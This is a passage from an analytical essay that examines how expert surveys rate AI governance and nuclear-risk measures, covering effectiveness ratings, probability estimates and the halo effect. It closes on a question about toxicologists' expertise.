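The Unjournal (2025), an organisation that commissions public evaluations of research, had two evaluators review the paper. Both rated it highly but objected to the sample, the statements and the conclusions. The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance"* (2025) warns that the panel may over-represent people who already care about safety, and that abstract agreement is hard to interpret as real-world support for a practice. In a longer extract, posted on the forum LessWrong as *Unjournal evaluation of "Towards best practices in AGI safety"*, the evaluator asks whether respondents would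 still support red teaming or audits that significantly delayed product releases. The survey did not measure this. It seems the most serious of the objections, because respondents have very little reason to withhold agreement when a practice has no stated drawback.

The evaluators also point out that the statements came partly from the labs' own practices and plans, so lab staff, who made up nearly half of the panel, may have been endorsing what they already did. Some of the ratings are consistent with this. Tests for dangerous capabilities and red teaming, which leading labs were already working on, averaged 1.9 and 1.8, while board risk committees, chief risk officers and internal audit teams, which no lab seemed to have, averaged between 1.3 and 1.4. But academics and civil society respondents also rated tests for dangerous capabilities at about 1.9, the same as lab staff did, which self-approval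 can't explain. Perhaps the labs had started with the practices that seemed most obviously sensible to everyone.

One evaluator agrees with the paper's conclusion that labs need to improve their risk management but can't see how it follows from the results. It doesn't follow from the ratings alone, because the survey asked respondents what labs should do but not what labs were doing.

### Twenty-seven measures and four risks

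The Unjournal's evaluation manager called for a follow-up with more careful sampling and sharper questions, and pointed to the survey by Uuk and colleagues as related work. That survey's questions were about effectiveness instead of adoption, and about four specific risks instead of safety in general: disruption of critical sectors such as power or digital infrastructure, damage to democratic processes, harmful bias, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) harms. Each of the 76 experts could give 108 ratings, one for each of 27 measures against each risk.

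For a selection of the measures, this table shows the percentage of respondents who somewhat or strongly agreed that the measure would be effective. The last column shows the percentage who put it in their top ten in a separate task.

| Measure | Critical sectors | Democracy | CBRN | Bias | In top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | 91 | 72 | 91 | 70 | 55 |
| Third-party audits | 79 | 62 | 87 | 79 | 64 |
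| Whistleblower protections | 72 | 66 | 75 | 70 | 54 |
| Advanced access for outside researchers | 75 | 66 | 82 | 80 | 39 |
| Capability restrictions | 72 | 49 | 75 | 33 | 41 |
| Prohibiting high-stakes uses | 61 | 46 | 55 | 41 | 46 |
| Safety drills | 64 | 43 | 63 | 34 | 16 |
| Unlearning | 37 | 16 | 50 | 26 | 9 |

Experts did not find every measure effective. Unlearning, which means trying to remove particular knowledge from a model after training, did worst overall, with an average of 32% across the four risks. Incident reporting did best, at 81%.

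The panel also distinguished between risks, at least for some measures. Three quarters expected capability restrictions to help against CBRN harms, but only a third expected them to help against bias. Safety drills, in which a company rehearses an emergency, scored 63% or 64% for the two risks that could strike suddenly and much less for the other two. In their written comments, the experts explained that drills suit acute dangers and that slow-building problems such as bias are hard to rehearse realistically, so these ratings seem to reflect a judgment about how the measure works.

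The ratings for whistleblower protections are harder to interpret. For each of the four risks, between 66% and 75% of experts thought the protections would be effective. They may be right, since an employee who can safely report a problem could reveal a biased hiring tool or a model that helps people make pathogens. But the ratings could also be this similar if experts just approved of whistleblowing in general. Only 12 of the 76 experts specialized in CBRN risks, so most of the ratings for those risks came from people with a different specialty. Some of them probably relied on their general opinion of the measure.

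Across all 108 combinations of measure and risk, about 64% of the variation in the percentages lies between measures and 21% between risks. The other 15% reflects how well particular measures suit particular risks, along with some sampling noise. (The 64% is not comparable with the 13% for the 2023 survey. Percentages for a whole panel have already averaged away the differences between people, which made up most of the variation there.)

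Uuk and colleagues had also screened the measures before the main survey. They preferred measures that experts had recommended for similar risks, or that had worked in related settings, and they refined the list after 15 people had rated 37 measures in a pilot. Measures that have all passed this kind of screening will get more similar ratings than a random selection of proposals would, even from respondents who think carefully about each one. The screening makes the high ratings less surprising, and it also makes them weak evidence about governance measures in general.

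The percentages count everyone who answered "I don't know" as not agreeing. For most measures this changes little, but 21% didn't know whether advanced information security would protect critical sectors. Counted this way, 63% agreed that it would, which ranks the measure 17th of 27 for that risk. Among experts who gave an opinion, about 80% agreed. A policymaker who read the 63% as lukewarm support would be mistaking "I don't know" answers for doubts about the measure.

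Experts could give a view on feasibility only by ticking "not feasible" in place of an effectiveness rating. The paper reports that at least 91% of experts considered each measure technically feasible, but this counts everyone who didn't tick that option, including anyone who never considered the question. An expert who ticked "not feasible" could no longer agree that the measure was effective, so the measures that experts most often called infeasible were bound to lose some agreement, with or without a halo effect.

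### Choosing ten

After the ratings, experts chose the ten measures that they thought would together reduce systemic risks most. Someone picking ten of the 27 measures at random would include any given measure 37% of the time. If 76 people picked at random, the share who included a given measure would usually be between 26% and 48%.

Five measures had totals above the range that random picking would produce: third-party audits (64%), incident reporting (55%), whistleblower protections (54%), risk assessments before deployment (53%) and, only just, governance structures focused on risk (49%). Another five fell below that range: unlearning, safety drills, training models to be harmless, registering large training runs with an authority, and restrictions on fine-tuning (further training of a finished model). The other 17 were within it.

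Uuk and colleagues recommend eight priority measures. More than 40% of experts chose each one, and more than half considered it effective against each risk. But 40% is barely above chance. Three of the eight are in the middle group: external assessment of a company's testing (45%), thresholds for intolerable risk (45%) and filtering of a model's inputs and outputs (42%). The list leaves out two measures that also meet both criteria, a requirement to invest in safety relative to capabilities and the release of powerful models in stages. Experts chose each of them 41% of the time. The choice of cutoff affects the case for the lower half of the list but not the case for audits.

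A total near 37% can reflect clear disagreement between groups of experts rather than indifference. About a third of the panel chose risk assessments before development, but only 2 of the 29 AI safety specialists did, compared with 24 of the other 47 experts. Some experts commented that nobody can yet predict a model's specific dangers before training it, and the AI safety specialists may have been more aware of this problem. The specialists chose staged release more often than the others did, at 17 of 29 compared with 14 of 47.

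The two tasks produced broadly similar rankings of the 27 measures. The rank correlation between the measures' average agreement ratings across the four risks and how often experts chose them is about 0.73. The agreement ratings therefore contained information about the panel's priorities, even though more than half of the experts endorsed most of the measures.

Some measures' ranks changed a lot, though. Prohibiting high-stakes uses ranked 24th in average agreement but 6th in the choice of ten. Advanced access for outside researchers fell from 4th to 14th, and a similar measure, access for vetted researchers, fell from 6th to 15th. The paper suggests that a prohibition may work better alongside other measures, while some measures may add less once others are in place. It also warns that the survey was complicated and that the shifts may only reflect inconsistent answers.

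Their explanation makes sense for the two kinds of research access, which overlap so much that an expert choosing ten measures might include only one of them. The prohibition on high-stakes uses may have risen because agreement percentages count mild and strong supporters equally, while experts choosing a top ten pick the measures they strongly prefer. A measure that a minority strongly supports can therefore get a lower agreement percentage than one with broad but mild support, and still be chosen more often. For CBRN harms, 34% of experts strongly agreed that the prohibition would be effective and 21% somewhat agreed.

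### Statements that conflict

The survey on thresholds by Schuett and colleagues had the largest panel and the longest list of statements among these surveys. Unlike the 2023 survey, it also included some conflicting statements, which is useful because a person can't sensibly agree with them all. For example, it had separate statements that AI companies alone should set thresholds, that governments alone should, and that panels of stakeholders should.

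Participants generally agreed that the decision should involve several parties, not companies or governments alone. They were divided over thresholds based on training compute, the amount of computation used to train a model. Some liked these thresholds because compute is easy to measure and outsiders can check it. Others objected that companies can game the thresholds and that they may soon stop working. Even so, participants widely agreed that training compute should not be the only test of whether a system poses unacceptable risk. If they had simply favored regulation in general, they would not have given this combination of answers.

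That is an encouraging sign that experts can make distinctions, but most of the statements concern the design of a single policy tool. A policymaker can't use them to judge whether thresholds would reduce risk more than audits or incident reporting would.

The panel also shrank as the survey went on. About 160 people rated each statement in the first of 13 questions, about 127 in the fifth and about 113 in the last. Most of the losses came early, so exhaustion near the end was not the only reason people left. Comparisons between early and late statements are affected because somewhat different groups rated them, and the people who remained may have been more patient or more interested in thresholds.

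### A panel that doubted mandatory audits

Romanosky and colleagues got much less enthusiastic answers in a three-round Delphi study they ran for the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, in January and February 2025. In a Delphi study, experts answer the same questions over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing how the group responded.

The experts rated most of the 11 categories of measures as uncertain in both desirability and feasibility. The most promising were incentives to find and disclose risks, and voluntary safety standards. Mandatory safety standards, government restrictions on particular actors, and mandatory audits were among the least promising. Yet almost two thirds of the experts surveyed by Uuk and colleagues put audits in their top ten measures.

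A difference between voluntary and compulsory audits can't account for this, because Uuk and colleagues told their respondents to assume that the law required every measure. They also told them to assume good enforcement, which probably matters more. In the comments, respondents worried that auditors might lack independence and that there are no standard methods for evaluating models. An expert who followed the instructions had to put those worries aside when rating audits. RAND's experts were judging whether a category was desirable and feasible, so such worries would count against it.

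"Feasible" also meant different things. Uuk and colleagues counted a measure as infeasible if the science or technology behind it was too immature, and 98% of their experts had no such objection to audits. RAND's experts thought the federal government was unlikely to adopt comprehensive measures within five to ten years. The same person could believe that audits are technically possible, that they would reduce risk if done well, and that Congress won't require them any time soon.

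The panels differed as well. Only 41% of Uuk and colleagues' respondents lived in the USA, and a quarter lived in the EU, which had just passed a law regulating general-purpose AI. Just 8% worked in industry. RAND's panel was entirely US-based and answered as a new administration was taking office. Nobody has put both sets of questions to the same people, so it is impossible to tell how much of the contrast comes from the panels and how much from the questions. The difference in questions alone could produce a large gap, even between panels with identical beliefs about how audits work.

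The experts' ratings in RAND's results closely follow how much each category of measure compels companies to do. Safety standards were near the top when voluntary and near the bottom when mandatory. Experts who thought hard about American politics could have arrived at that order, but so could experts who simply dislike government mandates. The differences in ratings are therefore weaker evidence than they might seem that the experts discriminated between measures. When measures differ in how heavily they regulate, a general attitude to regulation can spread their ratings apart instead of making them similar.

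The experts also became more sceptical about the feasibility of most categories by the end of the study. Such a broad shift more likely reflects a changed view of something the categories share, such as the prospects for legislation, than separate changes of mind about each one. Asking the same people twice can help to separate stable opinions from noise, but this is harder in a Delphi study because respondents learn what the others think between rounds. An expert who gives a new answer may have been persuaded, or may have been unsure all along.

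## Studies that ask experts for changes in probability

Probability estimates share a unit and have a clear zero, so they should make measures easier to tell apart than agreement ratings do. The most detailed evidence comes from the nuclear study by Williams and colleagues, in which the same people estimated how much each of six policies would cut the risk of a nuclear catastrophe and ranked the policies by preference.

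### Six nuclear policies

The crisis communications network would give the leaders of all nuclear-armed states a secure line to one another. Failsafe reviews would guard against accidental or mistaken launches. The AI policy would have five nuclear powers jointly assess AI models in nuclear command systems and suspend the use of high-risk ones. One treaty would ban nuclear tests, and another would stop the production of fissile material, the fuel for nuclear weapons. The last policy would end the US president's sole authority to order a nuclear strike.

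| Policy | Experts' median cut in risk (middle half of answers) | Experts who answered "no effect" | Superforecasters' median cut | Experts' average preference rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis communications network | 25% (10–51%) | 11% | 15% | 3.3 |
| Failsafe reviews | 20% (6–39%) | 22% | 10% | 3.8 |
| AI in nuclear command | 20% (4–40%) | 22% | 7% | 4.6 |
| Test ban treaty | 10% (0–33%) | 39% | 5% | 4.3 |
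| End of sole authority | 10% (0–25%) | 28% | 3% | 6.7 |
| Fissile material treaty | 9% (0–22%) | 42% | 3% | 5.2 |
| All six together | 50% (31–80%) | 4% | 42% | – |

The experts' median estimates for single policies differ by up to 16 percentage points, but the experts disagreed by more than that about every policy. The middle half of their answers spans 22 points for the fissile material treaty, where they agreed most, and 41 points for the crisis network.

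The "no effect" column gives information about individual experts, which the totals from agreement surveys rarely do. About 42% of experts thought the fissile material treaty would change nothing, but only 11% thought so of the crisis network. Even if all of the 11% were also among the 42%, about 31% of the panel must have expected the network to have an effect and the treaty to have none. Other experts may also have distinguished the two policies by giving them different numbers above zero.

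The study also provides data for testing whether one general attitude produced all the answers. Williams and colleagues averaged each participant's estimates for five of the policies, leaving out sole authority because some participants thought ending it would raise the risk. The median of these averages was a 25% cut, but the five median cuts in the table (25%, 20%, 20%, 10% and 9%) average only about 17%.

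A general attitude may have influenced the answers, but it can't have been the only influence. If it had been, any expert more hopeful than a colleague about one policy would have been at least as hopeful as that colleague about the other four. The same expert would then have been in the middle of the panel for every policy, and the two figures would have been equal. They differ by eight points, so the experts' order must have changed from one policy to the next. The superforecasters' figures differ by ten points (18% and 8%).

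Careless answers would also make people change places, and nobody asked the participants the same questions again to see whether their opinions were stable. But their written explanations suggest that many had reasons for their answers. Those who expected little from failsafe reviews argued that the reviews mainly prevent accidents, which they saw as a small part of the danger. Sceptics of the crisis network pointed out that some states have not answered existing hotlines.

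Superforecasters expected smaller effects from every policy than experts did, but ranked the policies in nearly the same order. The main difference in the rankings is that superforecasters expected failsafe reviews to do somewhat more than the AI policy, while the experts' medians for the two were tied. Rankings this similar are unlikely to come from random answers, but they could reflect either shared knowledge of how the policies work or a shared impression of which policies sound serious.

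Experts with more years in the field also expected less from the policies on average. Participants' views on four contentious issues, such as whether nuclear deterrence is fragile, weren't clearly related to how much they expected the policies to achieve. But these issues concern nuclear strategy, and the study didn't ask whether participants generally trust governments to solve problems.

### Answers of zero, and what people want

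In an earlier survey for the same study, participants said how various events by 2030 would change their estimate of the risk. Many events wouldn't change the median participant's estimate, including a North Korean nuclear test, summits between rival countries and submarines becoming easier to detect. The median expert's estimate would quadruple if somebody deliberately detonated a nuclear weapon outside a test. Participants therefore didn't feel obliged to treat every event on the list as important.

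Experts can hold strong views even when the median change is zero. The median expert would not change their estimate after an accidental detonation, but 49% of experts would raise theirs and about 15% would lower it because they think an accident might shock governments into action. Participants could also treat an event in these questions as evidence about the state of the world, which they were told not to do in the policy questions. The "no effect" answers in the table are therefore better evidence of how people judge policies.

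The unit also affects how different the policies look. The median expert expected the crisis network to lower the risk by 0.85 percentage points and the fissile material treaty to lower it by 0.01, a ratio of 85 to 1. The relative cuts were 25% and 9%, a ratio of less than 3 to 1. Because 42% of experts expected no reduction from the treaty, its median falls among the smallest of the remaining answers, many of which probably came from people who already thought a catastrophe very unlikely. A reader who saw only the percentage points would think the experts had found one policy enormously better than the other.

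Experts' median estimates for the test ban and the end of sole authority were the same, but 41% ranked the test ban among their top three policies and only 13% ranked ending sole authority that high. About 8% of experts thought ending sole authority would increase the risk, for example by slowing the US response in a crisis. That is too few to explain the whole gap, so other experts must have had reasons to rank it low that their risk estimates didn't reflect.

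The three policies with the largest median effects were also the three that experts thought most likely to happen. Their median probabilities of implementation were 15% to 20%, compared with 5% to 10% for the rest. A halo effect would produce this pattern, but a safety review may really be easier to arrange than a treaty that every nuclear-armed state has to ratify, and some participants gave reasons of this kind.

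Agreement ratings can also separate measures, so these results don't prove that probabilities do it better. In the 2024 survey by Uuk and colleagues, 91% agreed that incident reporting would be effective against CBRN harms, and 50% agreed that unlearning would be. The same subtraction used for the "no effect" answers shows that at least 41% of the panel endorsed incident reporting without endorsing unlearning.

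The nuclear study also did more to encourage careful thinking. The median expert spent about seven and a half hours on the two surveys, and the median superforecaster spent about thirteen. Participants received $525 on average and had to explain their forecasts in writing. An agreement survey that took as long, paid as much and required written explanations might separate measures just as well.

### Do the six policies add up?

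Probabilities have to obey rules, so researchers can catch some careless answers. For example, a person's overall estimate of the risk must lie between their estimate if an event happens and their estimate if it doesn't. Williams and colleagues dropped answers that broke this rule or contradicted the participant's own explanation. This removed fewer than 5% of the forecasts, but 50 of the 151 participants had at least one dropped. Agreement ratings can't be checked this way, because someone can strongly agree with everything on a list without contradicting themselves.

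The estimate for all six policies together makes another check possible. According to the median expert, the crisis network would leave 75% of the risk and failsafe reviews would leave 80%. If the two work independently, together they leave:

0.75 × 0.80 = 0.60

The median for all six was 0.50, so the other four policies would need to multiply the remaining risk by 0.50/0.60, or about 0.83. Their own medians imply a much larger effect:

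0.80 × 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.91 = 0.59

Multiplying all six medians leaves 35% of the risk, a cut of 65%, where the median expert expected 50%.

The experts may have thought the policies overlap. Suppose a faulty sensor could falsely report an incoming missile. A failsafe review might find the fault beforehand, or a call between leaders might clear up the false alarm. If the review has already removed the fault, the call prevents nothing further.

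The same calculation gives the opposite result for superforecasters. Their six medians multiply to 0.64, a cut of 36%, but their median for the whole set was a cut of 42%. They seem to have expected the policies to reinforce one another.

That conclusion would probably be wrong, because medians can't be multiplied together the way one person's estimates can. For example, three forecasters might each think that a different one of three policies would halve the risk and that the other two would do nothing. The median estimate of each policy's effect would then be zero, even though all three forecasters expect the full set to halve the risk.

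The averages across five policies give a better idea of what individuals believed. At least half of the superforecasters gave relative risks that averaged 0.82 or lower. Five numbers with a given average have the largest product when they are all equal, so the product for these people was at most 0.82⁵, or 0.37. If they had treated the policies as independent, they would have expected a cut of at least 63% from these five alone. The median superforecaster expected a cut of only 42% from six policies, so superforecasters probably expected overlap too. For the experts, the same calculation gives a cut of at least 76%, so they probably expected more overlap than the product of their medians suggests.

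Overlap is one possible explanation, but a respondent may also give all six policies 20% because it seems a respectable number. Those answers imply a combined cut of 74% if the policies work independently (1 − 0.8⁶). When the survey then asks about the whole set, 74% may seem too much, and the respondent may write 50%. The published medians don't show whether respondents did this or thought about overlap. Individual answers would help, since someone with overlap in mind should expect different effects from policies that address different dangers.

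The questions about events allow a rough check on whether an effect is plausible given how a policy works. An event's probability multiplied by its relative risk gives the share of catastrophes in which the event occurs. The median expert gave a 1.3% probability that a country would launch nuclear weapons by 2030 because it wrongly believed it was under attack, and thought this would triple the risk. Such launches would therefore occur in about 4% of catastrophes, or perhaps 14% if they remained equally likely until 2045. Preventing them is a main purpose of failsafe reviews, yet the median expert expected the reviews to cut the total risk by 20%.

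Some participants explained that reviews could also prevent deliberate escalation by improving decisions in a crisis, which might account for the difference. The inputs are also very uncertain. For the probability of a mistaken launch alone, the middle half of the experts' answers ran from 0.1% to 10%. The comparison is therefore more useful for asking respondents about the difference than for proving that they made a mistake.

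### Safeguards against AI-enabled epidemics

Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked similar questions in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, a Forecasting Research Institute study whose subject is closer to AI governance. They asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters to estimate the yearly risk, as of 2028, of a human-caused epidemic that killed more than 100,000 people. The median expert's baseline was 0.3%. Participants then considered 13 scenarios about what large language models (LLMs) might be able to do. In the scenario where AI matched the best of five teams of virologists at troubleshooting laboratory experiments, the median expert's estimate rose to 1.5%. Some other capabilities had effects of a similar size.

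Experts may have given similar estimates even though they distinguished the capabilities, because several scenarios may have described nearly the same world. A high test score doesn't cause an epidemic, but it is evidence of what a model can do in general, and a model that matches expert virologists on one hard test would probably do well on others. An audit and a licensing law are less likely to overlap in this way, at least if respondents follow an instruction to count only what each measure causes.

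In the influenza scenario, two safeguards together lowered the median expert's estimate from 1.25% to 0.4%. Under the first, developers would keep the most capable models' weights (the numbers that make a model work) private and guard against jailbreaks, which are ways of getting around a model's refusals. Under the second, companies that sell synthetic DNA and RNA would have to screen customers as well as orders.

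The relative risk is 0.4/1.25, or 0.32. If the two work independently, each might cut the risk by about 43%, or one might cut it by 60% and the other by 20%.

The Forecasting Research Institute emphasizes that the safeguards brought the risk down to 0.4%, close to the baseline of 0.3%. That is encouraging, but the safeguards would probably leave more of the danger added by AI than the difference of 0.1 points suggests. Screening also stops people who don't use AI, so it should lower the baseline itself to below 0.3%.

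The participants also misjudged how soon their scenarios would arrive. Most expected AI to match the team of virologists only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done it by April 2025. This mistake was about AI progress, not safeguards, so it is little evidence about whether 0.4% is a good estimate. But it does mean that the experts should have believed something closer to their 1.5% estimate for that scenario than to their baseline.

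A later survey shows that forecasters can adjust estimates of this kind in response to specific evidence. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 after seeing the results of a randomized trial by Active Site, which tested whether access to LLMs improves people's laboratory skills. They also predicted that the risk would double if a future trial found a fivefold improvement from LLMs. People expressing only a general fear of AI would have had less reason to adjust their estimates this way.

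Their estimates also moved closer together, but they had seen each other's forecasts as well as the trial results, so some may just have followed the group. Superforecasters predicted the trial's results more accurately than experts in biosecurity or virology. That is some reason to take superforecasters' estimates seriously when they disagree with experts, as they did about the nuclear policies. However, predicting a trial's results is a different task from estimating what a policy would do.

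### One set of mitigations, twenty-four risks

In their 2026 Delphi study, Saeri and colleagues asked experts to consider one loosely described set of "pragmatic mitigations" against 24 risks, rather than the usual many measures against one risk. For each risk and scenario, experts distributed 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). The results therefore provide both an average rating and a probability of catastrophe, and these give different impressions of how much the experts distinguished between risks.

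The average ratings fell by nearly the same amount for every risk, between 0.36 and 0.53 points. On this measure, the experts seem to have expected mitigations to help about equally with everything from toxic content to weapons.

The average is a coarse measure, however. Moving 10 of the 100 points from "catastrophic" to "severe" lowers it by only 0.1. The scale also treats each step as equal, although "substantial" physical harm means 1 to 99 casualties, "severe" goes up to a million deaths and "catastrophic" is anything beyond that. A mitigation that prevents the worst outcomes can therefore change the average by the same amount as one that prevents many small harms.

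The probabilities of catastrophe fell less evenly. Six of the 24 risks started below 10% and none ended below 5%, so those six fell by less than five points. The largest falls were about ten points. The table shows five risks for which Saeri and colleagues give enough figures to compare the scenarios.

| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 0.56 |
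| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | 0.57 |
| Power centralization | 18.0% | 11% | 0.61 |
| AI misalignment | about 17% | 9% | 0.53 |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% | 0.42 |

Four of the five relative risks are between 0.53 and 0.61. The six risks that started below 10% must also have relative risks above 0.5. An expert who assumed that mitigations cut any risk by a bit less than half, without considering the particular risk, would have given much the same numbers. The larger falls for the larger risks are therefore weak evidence that experts thought those risks were easier to reduce.

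Competitive dynamics, the danger that developers or states race each other and release unsafe systems, is the exception. It may have fallen further because the scenario assumes that organizations and governments make an effort to address AI risks, and if they do, they are already racing less. The difference could also come from the panel, since experts rated only risks they knew about, and 68 claimed expertise in competitive dynamics, compared with 120 in dangerous capabilities. The baseline is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 12.0% to 21.6%.

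Some of the experts' comments do fit the numbers. Power centralization had the smallest relative reduction of the five, and one expert called it "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk" because the companies that develop AI are well placed to keep its benefits. Another argued that cyberattacks would be a permanent feature of AI risk. Saeri and colleagues have published their data, so other researchers could test whether individual experts gave different relative reductions for different risks or roughly the same one for all of them.

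The survey had no question comparing measures such as audits and licences, so even a uniform discount would not show that these experts can't tell measures apart. Saeri and colleagues suggest a separate Delphi study on how effective and practical particular mitigations would be.

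## How liking or disliking regulation shapes risk estimates

An expert estimating how much third-party audits would reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe would have to consider how a catastrophe might start, how often an auditor would notice the danger in time, and whether anyone would act on the auditor's report. Doing this for 27 measures could take days. Deciding whether audits are a good idea is much easier, and most people who work on AI governance already have an answer.

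Psychologists who study the affect heuristic think people often answer a hard question by asking themselves how they feel about the subject. According to *Affect Risk and Decision Making*, people use the good and bad feelings they associate with something as a cue for other judgments, including judgments of probability. This takes less effort than weighing reasons, especially when the judgment is complex. An expert who relies on feeling still has to turn approval into a number, and the feeling doesn't determine which one. Two experts who strongly support audits might write 20% and 60%. But if they approve of regulation in general, rather than audits in particular, each will write roughly the same number for every measure on the list.

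Slovic (2007) describes an experiment in which feelings and quantities were only loosely connected. Separate groups of people rated their support for new airport safety equipment from 0 to 20. Support averaged 10.4 when the equipment would save 150 lives and 13.6 when it would save 98% of 150 lives, even though that is fewer lives. Slovic's explanation is that people can't easily tell whether 150 is a lot of lives for such equipment to save, whereas 98% is obviously close to the maximum. A survey respondent who bases an estimate on approval goes from a feeling to a quantity instead, but there is no reason to expect the connection to be tighter in that direction.

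Strong feelings can also make people neglect probability. A National Cancer Institute presentation (2020) cites an experiment by Rottenstreich and Hsee on a lottery whose prize was to meet and kiss one's favourite film star. The chance of winning made little difference to how attractive people found the lottery. An AI catastrophe is at least as vivid, so a respondent who reacts to the mere possibility of one might value a measure that removes 5% of the risk about as much as one that removes half.

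### Cadets and lecturers

The psychologist Edward Thorndike described the halo effect in 1920, using officers' ratings of their men. *Procedures in employment psychology* retells one case in which a single judge rated 137 aviation cadets. The judge's ratings of intelligence correlated 0.58 with ratings of leadership, 0.64 with character and 0.51 with physique. Intelligent cadets may well make better leaders, but it is hard to believe that their physiques are also so superior. The judge seems to have based these ratings on a single overall opinion of each cadet.

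That conclusion rests on what seems plausible. As with the bank's scores for AI platforms, the correlations alone can't show whether the qualities really went together. Nisbett and Wilson (1977) point out in *The Halo Effect* that ratings can also correlate without a halo effect if a person's standards for the two qualities overlap. In a governance survey, for example, a lawyer might call a measure effective if courts can enforce it, and feasible if existing law already covers most of it. Measures often meet both standards or neither, so the lawyer's ratings would correlate even if neither rating had influenced the other.

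Nisbett and Wilson therefore changed the overall impression and kept the qualities the same. They had 118 students watch a seven-minute interview with a Belgian lecturer who spoke English with a strong accent. Half of the students saw a version in which he was friendly and respectful toward his classes, and the other half saw one in which he was cold and distrustful. The students who saw the warm version liked him much more (5.48 against 3.18 on an eight-point scale). Most of them also found his appearance and mannerisms appealing, while most who saw the cold version found them irritating.

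The lecturer might have smiled more when acting warm, so the researchers showed the interviews without sound to 34 other students. Their ratings of his appearance and mannerisms hardly differed between the two versions, so the spoken words must have caused the original difference. The result for his accent is less certain, because he might have toned it down in the warm version and a silent video can't show that.

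Most of the students whom the researchers asked thought that liking or disliking the lecturer had not affected their other ratings. The researchers asked other students whether his appearance, mannerisms and accent had affected how much they liked him. Those who had seen the cold version said that these had made them like him less, but the influence probably ran the other way. Survey researchers therefore can't rely on respondents to tell them whether a general attitude influenced their answers. Their mistake also makes written explanations less reassuring. Participants in the nuclear study by Williams and colleagues gave sensible reasons for their estimates, but some may have chosen the number before they thought of the reason.

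A short description can be enough to create an impression. In *When You're Hot, You're Hot!*, people led to expect a warm lecturer judged him a more effective teacher than people led to expect a cold one. Whether they were told he taught physical education or social psychology made no difference. Many governance surveys also describe each measure in a few words, and "independent safety audits" sounds warmer than "compulsory government inspections".

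These experiments show that an impression can change specific ratings, but not how much of the similarity in an ordinary set of ratings it explains. Murphy, Jako and Anhalt cite Cooper (1981) for the traditional view that a rater's overall impression strongly influences ratings of specific qualities. Their review, *Nature and Consequences of Halo Error*, argues that every major part of this view is wrong or problematic, including the beliefs that halo errors are common, inflate correlations and do harm. A laboratory study, *Rating Delay and Rating Outcomes in Laboratory-based Performance Evaluations*, supports part of this criticism, concluding that measures of rater "error" such as halo don't always indicate inaccurate ratings.

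Lance, LaPointe and Fisicaro (1994), in *Tests of three causal models of halo rater error*, compared three explanations of halo: a general impression influences every rating, one striking quality influences ratings of the others, or raters fail to separate the qualities. They found the first explanation the most defensible. Solomonson and Lance (1997) then found that general impressions affected all the rated qualities about equally, and that the size of the error didn't depend on how closely the qualities were really related. If this also holds for governance measures, a favourable impression of audits would distort ratings of their cost and feasibility as much as ratings of their effectiveness.

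### Judging benefits from risks

Research on technological hazards is closer to AI governance. People who judge an activity to be risky tend to see little benefit in it. In *A psychological study of the inverse relationship*, Alhakami and Slovic (1994) linked this pattern to how favorably people view the activity overall. Someone who dislikes pesticides, for example, will tend to rate their risks as high and their benefits as low.

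In reality, risk and benefit are probably positively related, if they are related at all. Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000) point out in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* that society tends to ban activities that are dangerous and useless, so the dangerous ones that remain usually have considerable benefits. But people might also arrive at the inverse pattern, in which riskier activities are rated less beneficial, through careful thought. When asked about the benefit of pesticides, for example, they might subtract the harm first and report what is left.

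To test this, Finucane and colleagues had 54 psychology students rate the risks and benefits of 23 items, including cars, pesticides and bicycles. About half of the students had 5.2 seconds for each rating, with a countdown on the screen. Time pressure strengthened the inverse pattern between risk and benefit ratings, when it should have weakened the pattern if careful subtraction were the cause. The correlation across students, averaged over the items, was −0.37 with time pressure and −0.12 without.

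The evidence is weaker than these averages suggest, because the difference was statistically significant for only five of the 23 items. When the researchers instead calculated a correlation for each student across items, the averages were −0.45 and −0.33, a borderline significant difference. The two groups also worked at similar speeds, about 4.4 seconds per rating for the hurried students and 5.5 for the others, so feeling rushed may have mattered more than the one-second difference. Respondents to *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* took about fifteen seconds per rating, which is still too little time to think through how an audit would prevent a disaster.

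In their other experiment, students at the University of Oregon rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives, read a short text about only the risks or only the benefits of each, and rated them again. One text said that nuclear power had a good safety record, partly because of federal regulation. After students read it, their average rating of nuclear power's risk fell from 7.48 to 6.61 out of 10, and their average rating of its benefit rose from 5.25 to 6.02, although the text hadn't mentioned benefits.

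Individual students were less predictable. The texts moved the rating they targeted in the intended direction in only half of 657 attempts. In those cases, the other rating moved as the affect heuristic predicts 45% of the time, moved the opposite way 23% of the time, and otherwise stayed the same. A researcher could use this method to detect an influence on a group, but not to tell which members of an expert panel had answered based on their feelings.

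Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated the experiment with 1,552 people in the USA and the UK. The table shows how each kind of text changed the rating it did not discuss, on a ten-point scale.

| What the text said | Rating it did not discuss | Predicted change | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk is high | Benefit | Down | −1.01 |
| Risk is low | Benefit | Up | +0.74 |
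| Benefit is high | Risk | Down | −0.62 |
| Benefit is low | Risk | Up | −0.14 |

Three of the four predictions held. People who read that a technology had little benefit lowered their rating of its benefit, but they didn't raise their rating of its risk. Efendic and colleagues suggest that risks may provoke stronger feelings than benefits do, or that people know that useless technologies are seldom very dangerous. They also mention a 2019 study by Raue and others that did not find the inverse relationship.

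The replication is good evidence that information about risks changes judgments of benefits, but it is not direct evidence that feelings cause the change, because neither it nor the original experiment tested that. Efendic and colleagues make the same point about the original. People may instead simply understand "risky" as "bad" and "beneficial" as "good". The distinction matters less to policymakers than to psychologists, since either process would mix opinions about a measure's drawbacks into ratings of its effectiveness.

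### Does expertise protect?

Most participants in these experiments were students or members of online panels. Experts know more and might rely less on their feelings. Toxicologists are a useful comparison because their training should teach them the basic rule that the harm a chemical does depends on the dose.

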